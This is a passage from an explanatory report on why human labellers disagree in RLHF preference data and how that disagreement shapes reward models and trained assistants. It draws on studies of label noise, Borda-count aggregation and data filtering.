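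| Ambiguous everyday questions | 2.6% | How to survive, from someone with a $100-a-month apartment |

Other common categories were particular genres of writing (38.5%), explanations of concepts (23.6%), learning a skill (23.5%) and hypothetical scenarios (22.2%). A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's category labels 74.7% of the time.

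Open-ended prompts outnumber closed ones by three to one in this collection, but the ratio is probably lower in ordinary use. The researchers kept only prompts of 15 to 200 characters, which excluded most requests with pasted text, such as closed QA, summarisation and rewriting.

People also disagree about how open-ended a prompt is. Jiang and colleagues asked three people about each of 100 prompts, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended. For one prompt, two people thought there were more than 20 reasonable answers and the third thought there were fewer than three.

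The 31,250 judgements cover only 50 prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers (18,750 ratings) and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers (12,500 comparisons). Votes were often widely spread. On some pairs, they were split almost equally among all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

To find the most divided pairs, the researchers used this measure:

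$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of people who preferred each answer, $C_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who called them equal, and $C_{\text{total}}$ is the total. A split of 13 to 12 gives 0.48. If all 25 people call the answers equal, the result is 0.50, the highest possible value, so the measure can't distinguish a pair that divides people from one on which nobody has a preference. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing divided pairs and got similar results.

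#### How well reward models match people on close pairs

Jiang and colleagues then checked how closely automatic scores matched people's preferences. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column covers the 60% of pairs that people considered most similar in quality.

| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
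| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.239 | 0.179 |
| How predictable Tülu 3 70B found the answer | 0.463 | 0.327 |

Every correlation was lower on the similar pairs. Correlations were also lower for individual answers whose ratings varied widely. The Tülu 3 reward model's correlation with people's average rating was 0.462 over all 750 answers and 0.323 over the 123 with the most varied ratings.

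Some of this decline is a statistical effect. When people consider two answers nearly equal, more of the difference in votes comes from chance variation among the 25 voters, so even a good reward model would have a lower correlation on such pairs. The low correlations over all 500 pairs are more worrying. All four reward models in the table matched people less well than Tülu 3 70B's bare probabilities did, on the sort of creative and advisory prompts that programs can't mark.

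### Open-ended prompts compared with closed questions

Neither dataset measures whether labellers disagree more about stories and brainstorming than about closed questions. Jiang and colleagues collected no judgements on closed prompts. Zhang and colleagues report how common each cause of disagreement was, but not how often each type of prompt led to disagreement.

The assumption has some indirect support. Aesthetic taste was a factor in 14% and 22% of the diverging pairs, and it matters most in creative writing. A closed question also rules out most possible answers, so labellers who can check the facts have a shared reason to reject a wrong one.

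Still, labellers can agree on the facts and prefer different answers. The hot pot and Schrödinger's cat prompts both asked for explanations of established facts, but people disagreed over layout or technical depth. Labellers may also split as often on a closed question as on a request for a poem if the answer is difficult and neither of them can check it.

A team could test this directly and fairly easily by taking 50 of Infinity-Chat's closed prompts, having the same models answer them, and asking 25 people to judge each pair of answers. The pairs would need to have a similar gap in quality, because labellers readily agree on a good answer over a bad one for any type of prompt.

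### Whether models give the same answers

Labellers may also disagree because the two answers are almost the same. If both contain the same idea, labellers have only small differences in wording and length to judge. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is common on open-ended prompts, and call the effect an "Artificial Hivemind".

Researchers had 25 models each answer 100 prompts 50 times, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the study's best-known example, most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

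Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time-metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), followed by many rarer ones, including a glacier and a candle. In data from 43 of the original study's models, rivers had a 90.2% share and weaving 3.3%. The answers therefore concentrate on one idea, with many less common alternatives, rather than on two. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

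Schaeffer and colleagues also object more generally to the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which share neither a subject nor a format. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity may therefore come from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

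The concentration on rivers is in either case a practical problem for someone collecting comparisons. Two models asked for a metaphor about time will often both use a river, so a labeller's choice between them is little evidence of which ideas people like. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a developer can ask for different ideas before pairing the answers.

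### Labels without a stable preference

So far, a disagreement has meant either a mistake or a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a labeller may also have no preference at all. They draw on survey research, particularly a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again later. They divide labels into four kinds:

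- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording.
- A **measurement artefact** comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads the scale.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's values or tastes and should be fairly stable.

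#### Repeated ratings in PRISM

In the PRISM dataset, people talked to several chatbots and rated the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and sorted them by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

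One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

These cases show that some labels carry little information, but we can't tell from them how many do. The researchers sorted only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM as a whole. They classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this was almost inevitable because they counted an inconsistent rating as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

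Their broader estimate of inconsistency is too high. They flagged 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%) as inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 had identical replies. In the other 71, a person had given different scores to different replies, which may have been reasonable.

#### Rewording in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. Ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

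The wording mattered much more for technical subjects. Large differences occurred in 24.2% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22.2% for prompts about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5.0% for prompts about executives at Goldman Sachs. Labellers may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the technical requests as equivalent. The two reactor prompts' average ratings also differed by 15 points, so labellers as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher who matched the prompts did not.

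### Whether removing inconsistent labellers removes a minority view

Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To identify these labellers, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

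The researchers split the labellers at the median for consistency, so this filter excludes half of them. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a labeller's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers take this to mean that inconsistent judgements make the combined verdict too permissive.

The ratio is a seriously flawed measure of stability, because a labeller can have good reasons to rate prompts within a theme differently. Suppose one labeller rates five prompts about self-injury 95, 100, 100, 90 and 100. The variance is only 16, so this labeller looks very consistent. Another gives 5, 10 and 10 to prompts from people trying to avoid harm, and 90 and 95 to two requests for methods. This labeller's variance is 1,706, despite their more careful reading. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers expect labellers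 to give lower ratings to a self-injury prompt that mentions avoiding the risks.

Labellers who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary. This would make strict labellers look consistent and could explain some of the negative correlation. A filter based on this ratio may therefore remove people with a permissive but considered view.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five labellers. In it, 17 verdicts reverse when only the consistent half of the labellers votes, and 11 reverse when only the inconsistent half does. If 18.6% refers only to the 17, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and excluding inconsistent labellers reverses only about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also doesn't include a random half of the labellers for comparison, and their votes would probably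 reverse some verdicts too.

Repeated items are a fairer test, because a person judging the same answer again has no new reason to change their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. Before removing a labeller, a developer can look at the items that person judged the same way both times. If the labeller is still more permissive than others on those items, this is probably a real minority view, and the developer can keep the stable judgements and discard the unstable ones.

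### Differences between groups

Some minority views are more common in particular groups. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, where demographic factors systematically predicted substantial disagreement. Zhang and colleagues link disputes over refusals to earlier findings that people's background affects what they consider offensive.

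Labellers' backgrounds barely predict how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms from characteristics such as age, education and politics, and found only very small effects. A developer therefore can't safely screen out unreliable labellers by demographic group, but the choice of groups may still influence which answers are preferred overall. If a team records who made each judgement, it can check whether people agree more often within groups than between them.

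### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Expert labellers make fewer mistakes about facts, but they may still disagree about what a good answer should do. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented prompts about mental health. All three used the same detailed scoring guide, which had eight factors covering safety and quality.

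The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is higher when more of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 they give as the usual minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

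Much of the disagreement was systematic, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. Consistent differences in strictness can produce this even if all the raters rank the answers in the same order. Comparisons might therefore show better agreement than these scores do, since a strict rater is strict about both answers.

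The psychiatrists differed in approach as well as strictness. In interviews, each described a coherent approach, one centred on safety, one on keeping the person engaged and one on cultural background. If a user hints at suicide, a psychiatrist who puts safety first would presumably want the assistant to direct the user to emergency help immediately, while one who values engagement might worry that this would end the conversation. If their scores are averaged, the highest-scoring answer could be one that neither would give.

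Three people are too few to show how common each approach is, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing information. A psychiatrist normally knows a patient's history and can see how the patient reacts, but these raters had only a short text and may have imagined different patients. Even with full access to patients, psychiatrists in one set of field trials agreed on diagnoses with a kappa that ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the condition.

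### Signs and remedies

The remedies below mostly follow from the causes, and few of them come from experiments that tested the effect on a trained model.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The two answers carry out different tasks | Rewrite the prompt, or let labellers mark it as ambiguous |
| Length, format or complexity | A labeller makes the same kind of choice on many prompts | State the style the assistant should use, or record the split |
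| Taste in creative writing | Votes are split, but each person repeats their choice | Keep all the votes |
| Refusals | Labellers have strong preferences on both sides of a sensitive prompt | Write a policy on when and how to refuse |
| Missed errors | Labellers change their choice when someone points out the error | Provide sources and more time, or use experts |
| Answers too similar | Most labellers call the pair a tie | Pair answers with different ideas |
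| No preference | One person gives the same routine reply very different scores | Allow ties, and remove small talk |
| Preference formed on the spot | Ratings change with the wording or the order of answers | Ask about one quality at a time |
| Careless reading | Obviously broken answers get high scores | Discard those judgements and check the labeller's other work |
| Different readings of a criterion | Each labeller is consistent, but they explain "helpful" differently | Define the term with examples |
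| Group or professional outlook | People agree more within groups than between them | Recruit from several groups and record who made each judgement |

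## What a reward model learns when labellers disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when labellers disagree about which of two answers is better, training has to turn their split vote into a difference between the two scores. The size of that difference depends on whether the developer trains on every vote or only on the majority's choice.

### The score gap from a split vote

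Suppose five labellers compare answers A and B, and three choose A. Let $d$ be the gap $r_A - r_B$. If the developer trains on all five labels, the average Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{all}}(d) = -\big[\,0.6\log\sigma(d) + 0.4\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. It reaches zero when the model predicts that 60% of people will choose A, which gives

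$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 = 0.405$$

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, with a slope of $-(1-\sigma(d))$. This slope is negative for every $d$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, although the slope's magnitude falls from 0.40 at a gap of 0.405 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. A unanimous pair gets the same label as a pair that split the labellers, so its slope is the same at any given gap.

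In practice, the gap is limited by regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters or an early end to training, and by the rest of the data, because the model can't easily give every pair its own gap when many pairs look alike. Suppose that, on many similar pairs, each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer. A majority of five will then choose the longer answer on 68% of the pairs, and a model trained on majority labels will learn a gap of 0.77, nearly twice the correct 0.405. With 25 labellers per pair, the gap would be 1.70, so hiring more labellers and keeping only the majority label makes the exaggeration worse. Using one label per pair, as the InstructGPT team mostly did, avoids the exaggeration, because about 40% of the similar pairs will have a label in favour of the shorter answer.

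An exaggerated gap does the most harm when answers differ in several ways. If a factual error lowers an answer's score by 0.5 points, a long answer with an error outscores a short correct one when the bonus for length is 0.77 points, but not when it is 0.405.

Even if the reward model learns the correct gap between two answers, the finished assistant usually won't reproduce the labellers' 60–40 split. With a gap of 0.405 and $\beta$ at 0.02, the assistant that maximises the RLHF objective has odds of giving A rather than B that are over 600 million times the reference model's. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the assistant would reproduce the split only if $\beta$ were 1.

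### Random flips and systematic errors

Suppose labellers make random slips that flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If a share $p$ of careful votes would go to the better answer, the share in the data is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

When $p$ is 90%, the correct gap between the scores is 2.20. If 20% of labels flip, the better answer gets 74% of the votes and the gap shrinks to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher at any flip rate below 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that at 50% the labels contain nothing to learn from.

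More data can make up for random flips, but the number of labels needed rises steeply with the flip rate, $\varepsilon$. Flips multiply the vote's distance from 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, so detecting it takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This means 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its scaling trend persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, although the fit was slightly looser. It suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional samples.

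More data does not remove errors that consistently go in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including a preference for long answers and for fluent wrong ones. If 70% of labellers choose a fluent wrong answer over a plain correct one, the reward model fits the labels best when it scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and another million labels with the same split would not change that. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about biases that come from labellers' condition when they judge, but its evidence that more data won't help comes from other kinds of supervised learning.

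Some consistent biases cancel out. If labellers favour whichever answer comes second and the developer randomises the order, the bias helps good and bad answers equally. It still shrinks the gaps between their scores, as randomly flipped labels do. A bias towards length doesn't cancel out, because randomising the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

Reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the model scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%, where guessing gives about 0.5. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses only about 25% of them.

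### Score gaps on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two answers closer together when labellers disagree about which is better. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiPref twice, once using the majority label for each pair and once using every label as a separate example. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher in each of 500 held-out pairs. The table shows the averages.

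| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| No labeller rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Most labellers called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered its confidence on both, to 0.663 on divided pairs and 0.669 on agreed ones. A prediction of 0.663 is fairly reasonable for a divided pair, since a three-to-one vote is 75% and an even split is 50%. The prediction for agreed pairs is more obviously wrong, because nobody dissented on them.

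A small gap did not reliably identify a diverging pair. If it did, a model would give a diverging pair a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair much more than half the time. The model trained on all labels did so 43.8% of the time on MultiPref and 48.9% on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Two much larger public reward models, Skywork 27B and Nemotron 70B, did so 49.4% and 40.0% of the time on MultiPref.

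A HelpSteer2 model that predicted labellers' 1–5 ratings was a partial exception, with an average gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. But the gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where some labellers strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, which should have had the smallest gaps.

#### Why keeping every label did not help

The split-vote calculation applies to a pair the model has trained on. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, which is difficult when it gives each answer only one score. Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause, but a small example shows how the problem can arise.

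In this example, labellers compare three answers to the same prompt: a short one, the same short answer with a spelling mistake, and a long one. Nearly all of them prefer the clean short answer to the misspelt one. Half always choose the long answer over a short one, and the other half always choose a short one, misspelt or not. The last column shows the predictions from the best-fitting scores when the reward model trains on every vote.

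| Pair | Share of votes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean short answer over misspelt short answer | 95% | 79% |
| Clean short answer over long answer | 50% | 66% |
| Long answer over misspelt short answer | 50% | 66% |

No set of three scores can match all the votes. The long answer can tie with both short answers only if all three scores are equal, but then the spelling mistake would not lower the score. The best compromise understates the agreement on the first pair and predicts a clear winner in each of the two pairs that divided the labellers.

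Divided pairs may also have large gaps because their answers differ in obvious ways, such as length or format, that affect the score. The lower figures for ties fit this explanation, since people probably call a tie when two answers are very similar.

### Pooling the votes of people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores represent in such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was or which instructions the labeller followed. They proved that the scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For $n$ answers, this is equivalent to ranking them by

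$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

which is the average share of votes that answer $a$ wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

The proof relies on the condition for the lowest loss. Leaving out regularisation, this is

$$\sum_{b \neq a}\big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - P(a \text{ beats } b)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } a$$

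The prediction for a single pair can be wrong, but each answer's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, so an answer with more wins overall gets a higher score. In the spelling example, the clean short answer wins 72.5% of its votes on average, the long answer 50% and the misspelt one 27.5%, and their scores follow that order.

#### When the winner is worse on average

A Borda count measures how often people choose an answer, but not how much they benefit from it. Suppose two groups value answers A and B as follows.

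| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B but would lose little if they got B, while the other 40% would get no benefit from A. B is much better on average, but the reward model scores A 0.405 points higher because A wins 60% of the votes. Collecting more comparisons would not reveal that B is better, because they record only which answer each person chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone.

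The result can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developer adds an answer C, which the larger group values at 0 and the smaller group at 0.5. B beats C in every vote, while A beats C in 60%. B's average share of votes is now 70% and A's is 60%. The reward model scores B about 0.3 points above A and predicts that most people prefer B, although 60% still choose A over B. The larger group could exploit this by falsely ranking C above B, which would return A to the top.

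The researchers give the example of an assistant for US college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income applicants prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the aid. But the researchers also warn that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could cater to a small group with extreme preferences, which might be dangerous.

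A Borda count can conflict with average benefit, but the two rankings match if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others. Ordinary labelling mistakes may roughly meet this condition. A dispute over refusals does not, because the same answer is worth more to some people and less to others.

#### Mixing two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

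| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts. In this case the conflict came from the instructions, so it could have arisen even if every labeller had the same values. The researchers tested only its scores and did not train an assistant on them.

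### How label errors affect the finished assistant

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect a trained model. Because people disagree about the right answer, the researchers treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They had a 770-million-parameter T5 model write eight responses to each prompt and paired the responses at random. They then introduced errors into 5% to 50% of the labels, trained the T5 model on the pairs with DPO, and used the reward model to judge how often the trained model's responses beat those of the original. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing conversations.

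The win rate fell faster as the label error rate rose. Below 30%, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points cut the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could cut it by 20 to 30 points. This matches the rising number of labels needed to overcome random flips. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: labels flipped at random, errors that were more likely when two responses were close in quality, and random variation added to each response's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. But none consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't show that systematic errors are equally harmless at low rates.

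*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained with ordinary DPO on partly flipped labels with the same model trained on clean labels. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against the clean-label model, and the one trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. So a model trained on flipped labels can improve on its starting point, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, but gain much less than it would have from clean labels.

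Errors in training data matter even when a program checks the model's answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models performed measurably worse when 20–30% of the reference answers used in training were wrong. When all of them were wrong, accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, was 11.4 points lower than with clean data.

#### Whether real disagreement is noise

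In these experiments, the researchers know which labels are wrong because they corrupted them. Estimates of noise in real data can't be checked against known errors in this way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF comparisons are noisy. That is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers, so a large part of this "noise" may be disagreement between labellers.

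*CleanRM* (2026) rightly points out that error rates vary from one pair to another. But its examples of deviation from the "true preference" include a choice by annotators who value emotional validation. A correction based on that definition would remove those annotators' point of view along with the mistakes.

### When low-agreement comparisons help

If disagreement were only noise, a developer should train on the comparisons with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this using comparisons with more than one label from OpenAI's summarisation project. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of other summaries.

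| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one. The same sets gave the best and worst results when the researchers used the reward models to train a small summariser. They scored the summaries by word overlap with reference summaries, which is a crude measure of quality.

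The evidence for mixing agreement levels is only suggestive. The held-out comparisons were a random sample, so their agreement levels probably resembled the mixed set's more than the high-agreement set's, which would favour the mixed set. The high-agreement set did best at consistency with the source and the mixed set did second worst, so a developer who cares most about factual accuracy might prefer the high-agreement set.

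The results of Gooding and Mansoor and those of Gao and colleagues can both be right, because low agreement can come from bad labels or from close answers. Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels on the same pairs, while Gooding and Mansoor kept people's labels and changed which pairs were selected. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information that one label gives about a score gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a labeller picks the more popular answer. This is 0.24 when $p$ is 60% but only 0.05 when it is 95%, because a nearly unanimous vote shows that the gap is large without showing how large. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels cuts the 0.24 to 0.08. Close comparisons can therefore be informative, but corrupting their labels always makes them less informative. A set of only close pairs may still fail because it rarely shows what a plainly bad answer looks like.

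The two studies conflict more directly on filtering. When errors were concentrated among the pairs closest in quality, Gao and colleagues improved their results by discarding those pairs, which made up over half the data. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped at random, since that affects all pairs equally, and a very strict filter made every result worse. They also measured closeness with the same reward model that supplied the correct labels, which no developer has. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also recommends considering a filter for ambiguous pairs, after simulations in which noisier comparisons gave worse results. But it also created the ambiguity by corrupting data, so it doesn't show that pairs that are truly close in quality are harmful.

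### How prompt types change the weights

The influence of a disagreement also depends on how many comparisons its prompt type supplies. Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so if every comparison has equal weight, a ranking of nine answers counts six times as much as a ranking of four. If a developer collects 1,000 brainstorming prompts and 1,000 prompts of another type, but uses longer rankings for brainstorming, the brainstorming prompts will supply more of the comparisons.

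| Prompt type | Answers per prompt | Comparisons | Share with equal weight per comparison | Share with equal weight per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 9 | 36,000 | 86% | 50% |
| Closed QA | 4 | 6,000 | 14% | 50% |

Now suppose labellers choose the longer answer 70% of the time for brainstorming and 30% of the time for closed QA. If every prompt had equal weight, a reward model that didn't distinguish between the two types would learn no preference for length. If every comparison has equal weight instead, 64% of the votes go to the longer answer, and the model learns a bonus of 0.59 points for longer answers, including answers to closed questions. A real reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn both patterns, but it has fewer examples of the rarer one.

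Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons, so prompts with more comparisons didn't count for more. That doesn't correct for unequal numbers of prompts across tasks. Their comparison data had over 17 times as many generation prompts as closed QA prompts, so labellers' tastes in new writing had far more influence on the scores.

If the loss for each ranking is not divided by its number of pairs, a labeller who ranks nine answers has six times the influence of one who ranks four, because nine answers form 36 pairs and four form 6. Keeping every label as a separate example gives a HelpSteer2 pair with five labellers more weight than a pair with three, and dropping ties reduces the weight of any prompt type on which labellers often call a tie. A developer can check for these effects by adding up the loss weights for each prompt type and each labeller instead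 of counting prompts.

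## Choosing how to combine conflicting labels

Before training a reward model, a developer must decide how to handle conflicting votes. The developer can take the majority vote, drop the divided pairs, keep the split in the data, train separate models for different people, or use a written rule or another model to decide. A method that corrects careless mistakes can do harm when votes conflict because people want different things.

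### More labels or more pairs

The simplest option is to ask more people and take the majority. This assumes that every pair has a better answer and that labellers miss it independently of one another. If each labeller is right 83.6% of the time, as the slip explanation of InstructGPT's agreement rate implies, the chance that a majority of three is right is

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.584 + 0.344 = 0.928$$

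A majority of five is right 96.6% of the time. In a majority of three, the third vote matters only when the first two differ, so a team can ask two people and call in a third only if they disagree. This gives the same 92.8% accuracy as always asking three, with an average of 2.27 labels per pair. Similarly, for HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had three labellers rate each answer and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 labellers per answer.

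For training data, labelling more pairs once each is usually better than collecting several votes on fewer pairs. By the earlier formula for random flips, 30,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 13,500 error-free pairs, while the same budget spent on three votes for each of 10,000 pairs is worth about 7,300. Single labelling is better only if new pairs are cheap, and it doesn't suit test sets, where each label has to be right.

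When people are evenly divided over which of two responses is better, adding votes won't reveal a majority preference. Three labellers will all agree on a quarter of such pairs by chance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that a team needs 97 labels per pair to measure an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For 10,000 pairs, that is 970,000 labels. A team can tell that majority voting is failing if a new group of labellers reverses many of the verdicts.

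A plain majority vote also gives every labeller equal weight. In MultiPref, two of the four labels for each pair come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). If both experts choose one answer to a factual question and both crowdworkers choose the other, the vote is tied, but the team has good reason to favour the experts' answer.

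### Leaving out divided pairs

Researchers who filter out disputed samples assume that the remaining disagreement is mostly error, or at least not worth teaching. After collecting the extra ratings, Wang and colleagues dropped a prompt if the helpfulness ratings of either answer still differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This removed about 10% of the samples. They chose a fairly lenient cutoff because some differences reflected personal preference.

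A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered dataset scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on the much larger HH-RLHF. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and rating scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

A filter can also change the task mix. Based on the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, it will probably remove many vague requests, creative prompts and, in data like MultiPref, sensitive prompts that models refuse in different ways. Suppose half the pairs are factual and half creative, and the filter removes 10% of the factual pairs and 40% of the creative ones. The creative share falls from 50% to 40%. The team can detect this shift by counting each prompt type before and after filtering, and can then set a separate cutoff for each type.

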